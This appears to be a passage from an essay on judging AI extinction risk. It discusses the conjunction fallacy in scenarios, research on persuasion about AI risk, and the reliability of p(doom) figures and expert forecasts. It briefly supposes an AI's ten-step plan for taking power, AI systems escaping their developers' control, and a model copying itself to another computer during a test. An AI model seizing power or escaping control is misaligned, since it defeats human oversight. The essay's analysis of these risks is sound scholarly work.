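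Smalley and Drexler were both trying to prove more than an argument without numbers could. To show that building things by positioning molecules is impossible, Smalley had to rule out every design, including ones nobody had thought of. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his objections did not apply to self-replication, which bacteria already do. Drexler's best argument was that living cells are full of tiny machines. At a debate in Nottingham two years later, the physicist Richard Jones accepted this as proof that sophisticated machines are possible at that scale, but not that Drexler's kind are (Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005, in *Nanotechnology*). Biological machines are floppy and use the constant jostling of water molecules to move, while Drexler's would be rigid and would have to resist it.

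Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, thinks that Drexler and Smalley talked past each other because they had different goals and methods, and even different ideas of what an assembler was. Drexler was asking whether a machine could work in principle, and Smalley wanted instructions for building one. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, considers the controversy useful for exposing such assumptions. It was less useful for deciding whether to worry about runaway nanobots. By 2003 Drexler's own design had no roaming replicators, so people could have accepted his chemistry without fearing them.

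The "very short list" was the most promising point in the exchange because it was in effect a claim about numbers. If the wrong reaction has an energy barrier 0.5 electronvolts higher than the right one, then at room temperature it will happen roughly e^(−0.5/0.0259) times as often, or about four times in a billion. A product that took a million steps would contain a mistake only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the difference is 0.1 electronvolts, the error rate is about 2 per cent per step, and almost no product that takes a few hundred steps will be free of mistakes. Chemists could have calculated the difference for each proposed reaction, and the two men could have agreed beforehand on how many successes would make the list long.

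Experimenters could then have checked the calculations. In 1999 two researchers at Cornell had repeatedly used the tip of a scanning microscope to pick up a single carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. This showed that assembly by positioning is possible for one reaction, at about −260 °C. Drexler asked for an independent review in both of his letters, and The New Atlantis (2004) called on the government to restore a feasibility study. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the question. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions or the error rates, and it recommended funding experiments.

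## How stories and scenarios affect judgement of risk

Many people first encounter arguments about AI risk as stories, such as the parables of Yudkowsky and Soares or the month-by-month plot of AI 2027. Readers who find a story believable tend to think its outcome is likely. This is often a mistake, because the details that make a story believable also make it less probable.

In the Rotterdam story about the plastic-eating bacterium, each event helps to explain the next, from the short circuit to the insurers' refusal to cover ships, so the whole is easier to imagine than a bare statement that the strain will damage something on land. But every added event is one more thing that could turn out differently. For any two events A and B,

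P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

and this can never be greater than the probability of either event alone. If a story has ten details, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them come true. With twenty details, the chance is 12 per cent.

A detailed story is less probable than its outcome, because the outcome could also come about in other ways. The bacterium could do its damage in Osaka or Lagos, in the first summer or the tenth, and the probability of damage is the total across all these possibilities. Any detailed account of the future is improbable, even one of an ordinary year, so the improbability of the plot of AI 2027 is not a reason to dismiss extinction from AI.

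### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman tested how scenarios affect professionals' estimates of probability in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. Everyone chose from a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. The geometric mean was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because any year with both events is also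 a year with a suspension.

No forecaster saw both questions, so no one gave inconsistent answers. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, notes that this design helps because people asked only about the break had no reason to read it as "a break without an invasion". However, the design shows only that the two averages can't both be right, not which one was wrong. Poland was under martial law at the time, and forecasters asked only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, the scenario reminded the other group of a real danger, and 0.14 per cent was too low.

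A detail is most persuasive when it supplies a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a randomly chosen man, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made the same mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start with the easier question of how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and then don't lower their answer enough to allow for the chance that the cause won't occur. Suppose a Soviet invasion of Poland had a 1 per cent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 40 per cent chance of leading to a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations. The chance of both would be 0.4 per cent, so a forecaster who started from 40 per cent would have to lower the estimate to a hundredth of that figure.

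The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many errors of this kind disappear when the questions are about frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar. When they asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of a hundred, only 25 per cent did. Forecasters could use the same method by imagining a hundred versions of next year, counting those with a break in relations, and then counting how many of those include an invasion. This would make their answers consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

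Tversky and Kahneman also warn that thinking in scenarios leads people to overestimate a plan's chance of success. If an AI's plan for taking power has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the plan will probably fail. But it could fail at any of the ten steps, and each of those failures makes a less convincing story than success does. The same bias can make a reassuring story, in which a company finds and fixes every dangerous fault in time, seem more likely than it is.

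In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker thinks disaster stories have an unfair advantage because they are easy to invent in the "probability-free zone of our imaginations". He remembers the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warning his class in 1976 not to work on speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Weizenbaum had not imagined dictation software or automatic subtitles. His warning shows how one vivid story can keep people from thinking of alternatives, but reassuring stories are just as easy to invent.

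### When experts imagine more futures

Companies pay consultants to lead scenario exercises, partly in the hope that imagining many futures will make managers less overconfident. Tetlock tried such exercises on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts imagined ways Canada might break up and ways Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent, as they should, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

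The experts began with a vague idea that Canada might break up. They then imagined Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each scenario seemed plausible by itself, and the experts raised its probability without lowering the probabilities of the others. Someone could make the same mistake with the bacterium. She might start with a 10 per cent chance of serious damage on land, then consider separately whether the damage would start in cables, water pipes or hospital tubing, and give each 6 per cent. Her total is now 18 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the bacterium.

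The exercise had the greatest effect on experts whom Tetlock would normally trust. He divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in his research, but those who specialised in the country under discussion were the most likely to inflate their probabilities. Hedgehogs dismissed futures that didn't fit their theories, a habit that would presumably lead them to dismiss true warnings too.

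Caplan adds that the experts became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that never happened. This criticism is weaker for Canada, because Quebec's voters rejected independence by only 50.6 per cent to 49.4 in 1995, and an expert could reasonably have come to take secession more seriously. The total of 158 per cent was still a mistake, whatever the outcome. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 and reduce a 50 per cent chance to 32 per cent, but it wouldn't correct the estimates if the exercise had inflated some more than others.

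Experts are similarly divided in their judgements about the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to deny that history had nearly taken another course. When experts split the more violent ways the Cuban missile crisis might have ended into specific cases, they judged those endings more probable.

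These results should worry AI risk researchers, since many of them are open-minded specialists who regularly imagine how things could go wrong. Tetlock did not run his exercise on them, but they can check for the same error by writing down a probability for every outcome, including the dull ones, and seeing whether the total exceeds 100 per cent. When Tetlock and his colleagues later trained people for a forecasting tournament, their lesson on scenarios encouraged forecasters to imagine more futures but warned them about totals above 100 per cent.

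### Absorption in a story

A story may also absorb readers so much that they stop looking for faults. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known study of it, a set of four experiments, in 2000. One of their stories was about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who reported being more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. In another experiment, more absorbed readers found fewer passages that seemed false.

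Readers who already held beliefs that fitted the story might have found it more absorbing. Green and Brock therefore gave some readers instructions that made absorption harder, and those readers ended up with beliefs that fitted the story less well. Labelling the story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference. If the same is true of scenarios about AI, a note on the front page saying that the authors don't expect these exact events may affect readers less than intended.

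Later research supports a modest effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard found an average correlation of about 0.17 between reading a story and holding the beliefs it favours, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs. It compared readers with people who had not read the story, so it doesn't show that stories persuade better than arguments do. A 2015 meta-analysis of health research by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect than stories on beliefs and attitudes, but less on what people intended to do.

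### What changes people's minds about AI

Experiments on AI risk itself are recent and mostly small. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each one of four passages to read. The passages were an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the passages had a significant effect on respondents' views. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Readers rated Russell's argument the most convincing, and one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

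People's views changed more at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took part in a conversation and answered questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. The average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because the survey offered only seven ranges. Sixty-one per cent of people didn't change their answer.

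| Familiarity with the subject | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | −4 |

Newcomers presumably had more to learn, though they may also have known fewer objections. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which is too few to indicate much. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker helped write the study. The survey results also don't distinguish the effect of Soares's arguments from that of his examples, his manner, or the pressure to agree with a speaker still in the room.

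Research on conspiracy theories has done more to separate these influences. In *Just the Facts (2026)*, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and let the AI offer only relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by about 12 points, much the same as when the AI was told to persuade. Every version that kept the facts almost certainly kept at least half of the original effect, but the researchers could not conclude this about the version without facts. These results are encouraging for people who prefer arguments to stories, but they may not carry over to AI takeover, because there are many more facts about a past event than about one that has never happened.

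Stories may make a danger feel closer than an expert's summary does. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), one on science funding and the other on protecting satellites from hackers, people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. The risks felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's short account, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The stories also raised support for the policies more than the expert's account did, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. So people can feel close to a risk without becoming much more willing to act on it, and neither the feeling nor the support is an estimate of probability.

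Extinction also seems to be a weak theme for a campaign. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked extinction fourth of the six themes. A very short story about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their beliefs. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to care about preferences.

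A young researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a fierce public debate about human extinction from AI. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds this odd because other people had been giving the same warnings for years. Perhaps people respond more to an insider who gives up a job than to the argument behind the decision. Ball attributes the reaction to the AI industry being allowed to set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He wants critics to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. He may be right about why the story spreads, but a story can serve an industry's interests and still be true, so critics still need to address the probabilities.

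### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as biased decisions, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

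In the first and third experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. One sign that the headlines might distract from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

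This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, though a long and absorbing story might have a stronger effect. More importantly, people can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a legislature with limited time or a charity with limited money may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. On that question, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were still paying attention to current harms as talk of extinction increased.

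### What scenarios do well

The strategists at van der Heijden's mainframe company had forecast the total demand for computing power but not the kind of machine that would supply it. To use invented figures, if total demand grew tenfold while the mainframe's share fell from 90 per cent to 5, demand for mainframes would fall by 44 per cent, even if the forecast of the total was perfect. A scenario in which laptops were widespread would have shown the strategists that their plan depended on the mainframe's share, without requiring them to decide how likely laptops were.

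Harford thinks the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. He similarly doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI. A p(doom) of 10 per cent doesn't indicate whether governments should spend money on vaccines against engineered viruses or on finding AI systems that have escaped their developers' control. Still, the mainframe anecdote is itself a persuasive story, and van der Heijden had run scenario planning at the oil company Shell. Hindsight makes it easy to pick the right scenario, but a science-fiction writer in the 1970s would also have offered the company plenty of wrong ones.

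Climate scientists use a stricter kind of scenario called a storyline. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defined it in 2018 as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future ones plausibly might, with no probability assigned in advance. Researchers can make one by simulating a real past storm in a model with warmer air and sea. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the same storm in a world two degrees warmer might drop about 14 per cent more rain. Engineers can then check whether a town's drains would handle that much rain. The storyline describes what would happen if the storm came, but not how likely the storm is, because that depends on changes in winds that climate models predict much less well.

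Storylines are trustworthy because tested physics connects one step to the next. AI scenarios have no equivalent, so readers mostly have to rely on the authors' judgement that one event would lead to another. Researchers can test a few of the connections, for instance by checking in a sealed environment whether a current model can copy itself to another computer. A scenario built from tested steps would still lack a probability, but it would be a better test of a company's safety plans.

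Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios but accept that they can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability. By the conjunction rule, an outcome is at least as probable as any one story that leads to it, so someone who admits that one route to an outcome is open can't consistently call the outcome impossible. A scenario doesn't help set an upper limit, because there may be other routes that nobody has imagined.

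Stories are a good way to find dangers that nobody has listed and to test whether a plan would survive them, but a poor way to judge how likely those dangers are. Scenario planners usually hold that there are too many possible futures to judge by anything but plausibility, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) propose combining the two approaches, with scenarios suggesting the questions and forecasters supplying the probabilities. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a method of this kind, from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, that concentrates on factors that are both important and uncertain. For the bacterium, the Rotterdam story might lead planners to ask forecasters how likely inspectors are to find the strain on a harbour cable within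 two years. Inspectors could check the answer, and finding the strain would give the port time to replace its cables.

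## Expert authority and personal probabilities of disaster

Forecasters can put a probability on whether inspectors will find the strain on a harbour cable, because somebody will know the answer within two years. Nobody will ever check a forecast of human extinction this way, so the public has to decide how much to trust the forecaster.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries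 about later systems that could improve themselves. He also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Critics objected more to the number than to the worry behind it. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that nobody has a formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Even Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks and thinks 10 per cent is "not unreasonable", told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hubinger didn't calculate his figure, as the critics say, but it could still be informative if he is better placed than most people to judge the danger.

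### What a p(doom) refers to

Figures that people quote as p(doom) often refer to different events. The figures below come from Wright and two essays by Scott Alexander, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
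| Hubinger, earlier | about 80% | existential catastrophe from AI | none given |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | AI destroys all humans | 2100 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | AI causes a global catastrophe | none given |
| Paul Christiano, AI researcher | 50% | "doom" | shortly after AI reaches human level |

Hubinger's two figures don't conflict, though he may appear to have become far less worried. An existential catastrophe could leave people alive but permanently powerless, or it could happen after 2036, and "more than 10 per cent" doesn't exclude 80 per cent. People also lose track of deadlines when they repeat a figure. Shendruk gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of 2036, which more than doubles the implied risk per year.

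A p(doom) also depends on what the person giving it expects people to do about the danger. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect it. A commenter on one essay about these numbers pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human effort and companies work on controlling their products anyway. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 30 per cent without new laws and 2 per cent with them, and sees a 70 per cent chance of the laws passing. Her p(doom) is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30, or about 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent with or without the laws would report the same number, but his estimate would give no reason to pass them.

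### What listeners assume

People who are used to stating credences treat "I think there is a 20 per cent chance" as a report of their own belief. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that when an expert gives a probability about their own field, a general audience also reasonably assumes that some procedure produced it. Most of the probabilities people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, do come from a known procedure. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust, then admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

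Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but editors left those words out when they put the number in headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Valentine suggests four ways round the problem and isn't very happy with any of them. A researcher can explain that there are no good models and then give a number, but journalists may quote only the number. Saying there is "a small but serious chance" is safer but less precise. Citing the median from a survey of researchers is accurate, but it doesn't convey the speaker's own view, and the survey's respondents had no procedure for estimating the risk either. Finally, a researcher can refuse to give a number and say only that the risk is far too high. Explaining first is probably the best option, because journalists sometimes report the explanation too. Harford's column, for example,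 quoted Hinton's 10 per cent together with his admission that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### Three routes to a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, none of which works for extinction from AI.

Inductive estimates of risk rely on past cases. Car insurers use the accident records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, as Knight did, that uniqueness is a matter of degree. But they think these comparisons provide no information about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence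 and whether people would lose control of it.

Deductive estimates of risk start from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid large enough to end civilisation hit the Earth, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests. This works because an impact is a purely physical event, whereas the course of AI depends on inventions and governments, for which nobody has equations.

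The remaining basis for a forecast is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on it still needs evidence or theory, but does not have to show it.

Alexander had already defended such numbers, partly because they are convenient. If a team of engineers reports that a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely", listeners can't tell whether it is as unlikely as a trip to Pluto or as unlikely as a trip to another galaxy. "About 5 per cent" is clearer. He also denies that a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who doesn't know which way it is biased. In his view, anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a number can ask, but Valentine's complaint is, in effect, that the public doesn't know it needs to.

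Alexander's best argument is about Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. In his example, they say there is a 17 per cent chance that a president will be impeached. Things they rate at 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and they revise their estimate sensibly as news comes in. An oil trader who relied on such estimates would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call a number like that the chance of impeachment.

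This argument is convincing for impeachment. For extinction from AI, however, nobody can check whether events given a 17 per cent probability happen 17 per cent of the time, no trader can profit, and good forecasters disagree widely. The only remaining support for the number is that it may change sensibly in response to news. Alexander therefore shows that a probability for a one-off event makes sense, but not that anyone's figure for this event is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about the principle, but object to governments using these particular numbers.

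Their argument applies to low numbers as well as high ones. They suspect that even the lowest published medians may be vast overestimates, but they have no better way of knowing this than Hubinger has of knowing that the risk exceeds 10 per cent. They do give some reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among those who work on AI safety.

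They also argue, less convincingly, that common scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the mean of the range rather than the median, which is usually lower. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 3.7 per cent. But the mean is the right number for anyone deciding what to do, as it was with the Analytica model.

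### Can a track record identify the right forecaster?

Forecasters who can't explain a number might still ask for trust because of their past results. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that past results are poor evidence of whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, and G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G puts a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their answers differ on only one question in a hundred. Forecasters can be given a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions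 to be 95 per cent sure that F would score better than G.

The number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. About 100,000 questions would be enough if they answered the same ones, and about 1,000 if those were all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happens, either the figures were too high or something with a 5 per cent chance has occurred. Organisers of forecasting contests could therefore test for such exaggeration with a few hundred questions about rare events, but they would still have to assume that people who exaggerate the risk of dam failures also exaggerate the risk of extinction.

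### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful attempt to get good probability estimates from experts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

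On the long-range questions, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction. This method had worked as well as ordinary scoring in a trial on the effects of COVID policies. It assumes that the easiest way to guess what other careful people will say is to work out the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction, where there is so little evidence. They also worry that participants in any future tournament will simply start from the published medians.

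| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | almost zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of eight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Four months should have been long enough for the experts to pass on any facts about AI that the superforecasters didn't know, so a difference in knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

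In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters. It found that much of the disagreement came from differences in outlook that went beyond AI. For example, a new fact about neural networks won't do much to persuade someone who thinks that societies nearly always adapt to new technology in time.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the forecasters' to the AI experts'. The experts did better on AI questions, though both groups underestimated progress. According to Forecasting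 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that AI models achieved on three tests, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent.

Suppose a reader trusted the two groups equally in 2022, and so put the chance of extinction halfway between their medians, at 1.7 per cent. If the three tests are treated as independent, the experts' forecasts made the results about 17 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. The reader should then give the experts about 95 per cent of the weight, which raises the estimate to 2.9 per cent. This overstates the evidence, because the same general progress improved the scores on all three tests. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the experts get roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the weight and the estimate is about 2.3 per cent.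 Both estimates assume that people who are better at forecasting test scores are also better at forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction.

Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, has since joined the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 per cent by 2050. Extinction would involve at least a billion deaths, so anyone who accepts these forecasts must put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 below 5 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice that for a period less than half as long, so his average yearly risk is more than four times as high.

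People will be able to score AIRO's forecasts for smaller losses. But the systems learned from human writing, which includes many forecasts of AI risk, so if they agree with the superforecasters, that is not fully independent support.

### Goldman's tests

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each one argues, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, the interests or biases that might affect them, and how their past judgements turned out.

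A layperson who can't follow the technical details may still notice who answers objections and who avoids them. A p(doom) by itself doesn't help them do this, because it contains no argument. Alexander replies that citing Bengio's 20 per cent is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because it tells people that an informed person has found the arguments convincing, and they can then read Bengio's. That seems fair as long as they do read them, but with AI they will also find other distinguished researchers who have read the same arguments and disagree.

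Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This seems to support the people who are worried, but how strongly depends on how independently the researchers formed their views. Goldman warns that a follower who would believe whatever the leader says adds nothing to the leader's testimony. Suppose that researchers are twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ten who reach that view independently should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them simply took it from the tenth, the odds should only double. AI researchers are somewhere in between, since they have their own experience with the technology but have mostly heard the same few arguments about where it leads. In an earlier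 paper on thousands of AI researchers' forecasts, which Shendruk quotes, the people who ran the survey said there were signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters".

Nobody is an expert on human extinction from AI as a whole. When Pindyck asked experts about climate catastrophe instead of running a model, he could at least find people who had spent their careers on the climate. For AI, the relevant knowledge is spread across several groups. AI researchers know most about what future systems may be able to do and how training can go wrong. Economists know more about how quickly companies adopt a technology and what incentives would lead them to cut corners on safety. Superforecasters are good at judging whether governments will act by a certain date. It might therefore make sense for each group to estimate only the steps it understands in a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's.

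Track records are the most useful of Goldman's tests when they exist, because a layperson can check whether an eclipse came on the predicted day without knowing any astronomy. On AI progress, the tournament gives the experts a modest advantage. Economists have a poor record of predicting sudden breaks from a trend. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that forecasters had predicted, a year ahead, only two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s, and recessions are far more familiar than AI takeovers. A track record also has to include the failures. Harford recalls that Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by heavily advertising the predictions that came true.

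### Who gains from warning, and who from reassuring

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when the September warnings came, and Wright thinks there is "almost certainly some truth" in the suspicion that talk of doom makes their products seem more impressive. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres was growing. She also notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings. This is slight evidence against the idea that the warnings were advertising, although share prices fall for many reasons.

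Alexander thinks all such theories are clearly false. Academics in the survey were worried without having a company to promote. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry. Some people have also risked or given up money because of their views. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

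This is good evidence that many of the people who warn about AI mean what they say. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's further claim that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, because he relies on examples and a survey of mostly outsiders rather than a comparison of the two groups. Sincere people can also be wrong, as when some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings in 2011 before the day he had said the world would end.

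The people who offer reassurance have interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to political groups linked to the industry, or to the White House.

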